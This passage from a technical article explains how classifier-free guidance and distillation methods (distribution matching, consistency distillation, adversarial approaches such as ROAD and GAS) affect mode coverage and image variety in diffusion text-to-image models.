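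With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a guidance scale of 7 gave the best result for a single image on one benchmark. A scale of 3.5 overtook it after a few draws, and sampling without guidance eventually did too. In five of six comparisons, the number of prompts that the model never satisfied was also higher at a scale of 7 than without guidance. But with FLUX.1-dev, another text-to-image model, a scale of 3.5 stayed ahead on the same benchmark for every number of images tested, so moderate guidance was not always harmful.

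The simplest remedy is a smaller guidance scale. Another is to apply guidance only at some noise levels. Once the noise is low enough that two modes no longer overlap, p(c|x) is nearly constant within each, so guidance can hardly move samples between them. If the sampler applied guidance only at those noise levels, the snowy dogs would keep almost all of their 20%, and guidance could still sharpen the images within each mode. But real images separate into groups at many noise levels, so any range chosen for guidance preserves some proportions and not others.

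Denoising training does not cause these problems. The same network has higher recall without guidance, and anyone who generates images can change the guidance scale.

### Why distillation can bring the GAN problem back

Distillation trains a student that needs one or a few steps to imitate a teacher that needs many. One approach, distribution matching, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\text{student}(\cdot\,|\,c)\,\|\,\text{teacher}(\cdot\,|\,c)\right)\right]$$

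which is a reverse KL with the teacher in place of the data. Neither density is available, so the method estimates the gradient from the difference between the teacher's score and the student's. A Score GAN uses the same signal. The average runs over the student's own samples, so a mode that the student never produces contributes nothing directly. Adding noise to the samples gives missing modes some pull, but only where the noisy modes overlap.

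Guidance makes the problem worse if the student imitates a guided teacher. In the dog example, dropping the snowy mode raises the reverse KL by 0.223 nats without guidance. At a guidance scale of 4, the teacher gives that mode a weight of only 0.4%, so dropping it raises the reverse KL by 0.004 nats. Some methods also train the student against a discriminator that compares the student's images with real ones, which brings back the flat scores and shifting targets of GAN training.

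In consistency distillation, by contrast, the teacher's deterministic sampler maps each starting noise vector to a particular image, and the student learns to predict that image from any point along the sampler's path. If 20% of the noise vectors lead to the secondary mode, 20% of the student's targets lie there. Missing that mode therefore produces a large error directly, as in denoising training. With the main mode at +1 and the secondary mode at −1, a student that always predicted +1 would have an average squared error of 0.8.

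### Five distilled models and their teachers

Wang and colleagues compared five distilled text-to-image models with their many-step teachers, generating 256 images per prompt with each model on four benchmarks. Every student beat its teacher when only one image per prompt counted. As the number of images grew, the teacher overtook the student in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The four exceptions were all for LCM-SDXL, a consistency model. Sana-Sprint, which combines consistency training with an adversarial loss, was overtaken by its teacher.

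The students' images were also more alike. For three prompts that both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its distilled version always satisfied, the average distance between CLIP features was 2.5 to 3.4 times larger for the teacher. A test of correctness alone would show no difference between the two models on these prompts.

The five pairs differ in network, data and training method, so Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment. They distilled the same teacher, FLUX.1-dev, into the same four-step design, changing only the loss:

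| Method | Loss | Coverage during training | Variety of images for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMD2 | Distribution matching and a discriminator | Rose, then fell | Shrank sharply |
| ADD | Discriminator, without distribution matching | Peaked early, stayed below the teacher | Stable, but well below the teacher |
| MeanFlow | Prediction of the teacher's average movement | Rose throughout, ended above the teacher | Nearly constant |

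Coverage here means the average best score among 64 images, and variety means the distance between CLIP features. MeanFlow has no discriminator and learns a shortcut along the teacher's path, like consistency distillation.

Guidance alone doesn't explain the difference, since DMD2 and MeanFlow both used a guidance setting of 3.5. DMD2's coverage also declined late in training at a setting of 1, and more steeply at higher settings. At a setting of 7, the DMD2 student late in training fell behind its teacher from eight images onwards, and trailed it by more than 11 points at 64 images.

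Pass@k depends on the correctness of images as well as their variety, so the MeanFlow student could score higher than its teacher without covering more of the data. It is also a poor measure of proportions, because with 64 images it is above 0.99 whether a tenth or half of them succeed. But the distances between DMD2's images fell along with its scores, so a loss of variety probably explains much of the decline.

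The pattern was similar for video. Two models distilled from Wan by distribution matching outperformed it at first, but lost their lead as the number of videos grew. A consistency model had lower visual quality than Wan throughout, but its prompt-matching scores tended to catch up.

Where a teacher surpassed its student in coverage, denoising training had produced the wider coverage and distillation reduced it. LCM-SDXL and the fully trained MeanFlow student covered at least as much as their teachers, so the loss depends on the distillation method.

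### Adversarial distillation with better safeguards

Recent work has tried to make adversarial distillation more reliable while keeping its images sharp. In *ROAD*, Li, You and Huang (2026) train a one-step student with a discriminator alone, using the teacher only to initialize the student's weights. The discriminator receives features from a fixed image encoder after a random transformation has mixed them. Earlier methods drew this transformation once and kept it.

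With a fixed transformation, the student improved quickly and then deteriorated. Some differences between real and generated images barely show up after any given transformation, so the discriminator corrects them slowly. When the researchers swapped in a new random transformation at six points in training, the gap between the discriminator's average scores for real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0, which shows how closely it had adapted to one transformation of the features. Redrawing the transformation every 5,000 training steps improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08 for a student of the text-to-image model SDXL. Standard ways of keeping a discriminator from memorising its training images barely helped.

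*ROAD* also changes the penalty on the discriminator's slope. The discriminator gives many scores per image, and the usual R₁ penalty applies only to the slope of their average. If one score has a slope of 5 and another a slope of −5, the average is flat and the penalty is zero. *ROAD* instead penalises the average of the squared slopes, which is 25 in this case. Together, the two changes lowered FID to 11.03, compared with 19.29 for the SDXL teacher at a guidance scale of 6.

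A student with a lower FID than its teacher doesn't necessarily cover more modes. The student trains on real photographs, while guidance narrows the teacher's output, so the student may match real images better on average and still miss rare modes. The student's late deterioration resembles DMD2's decline, but FID can't distinguish a loss of variety from a loss of image quality.

In *GAS*, Oganov, Bykov and colleagues (2025) leave the diffusion network unchanged and train only its sampler. Each step computes a weighted sum of all the earlier points on the path and the directions the network predicted there. Training adjusts these weights and the noise levels at which the network runs. One loss compares the final image with the teacher's image from the same starting noise. A second is the paired GAN loss with penalties at real and generated images, which the researchers chose partly because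 it discourages mode dropping.

The first loss gives every noise vector its own target, as consistency distillation does, so the discriminator mainly has to correct fine details. The sampler also has only a few weights to adjust, which gives it much less freedom to collapse than a retrained generator, but it still runs the full diffusion network several times for each image.
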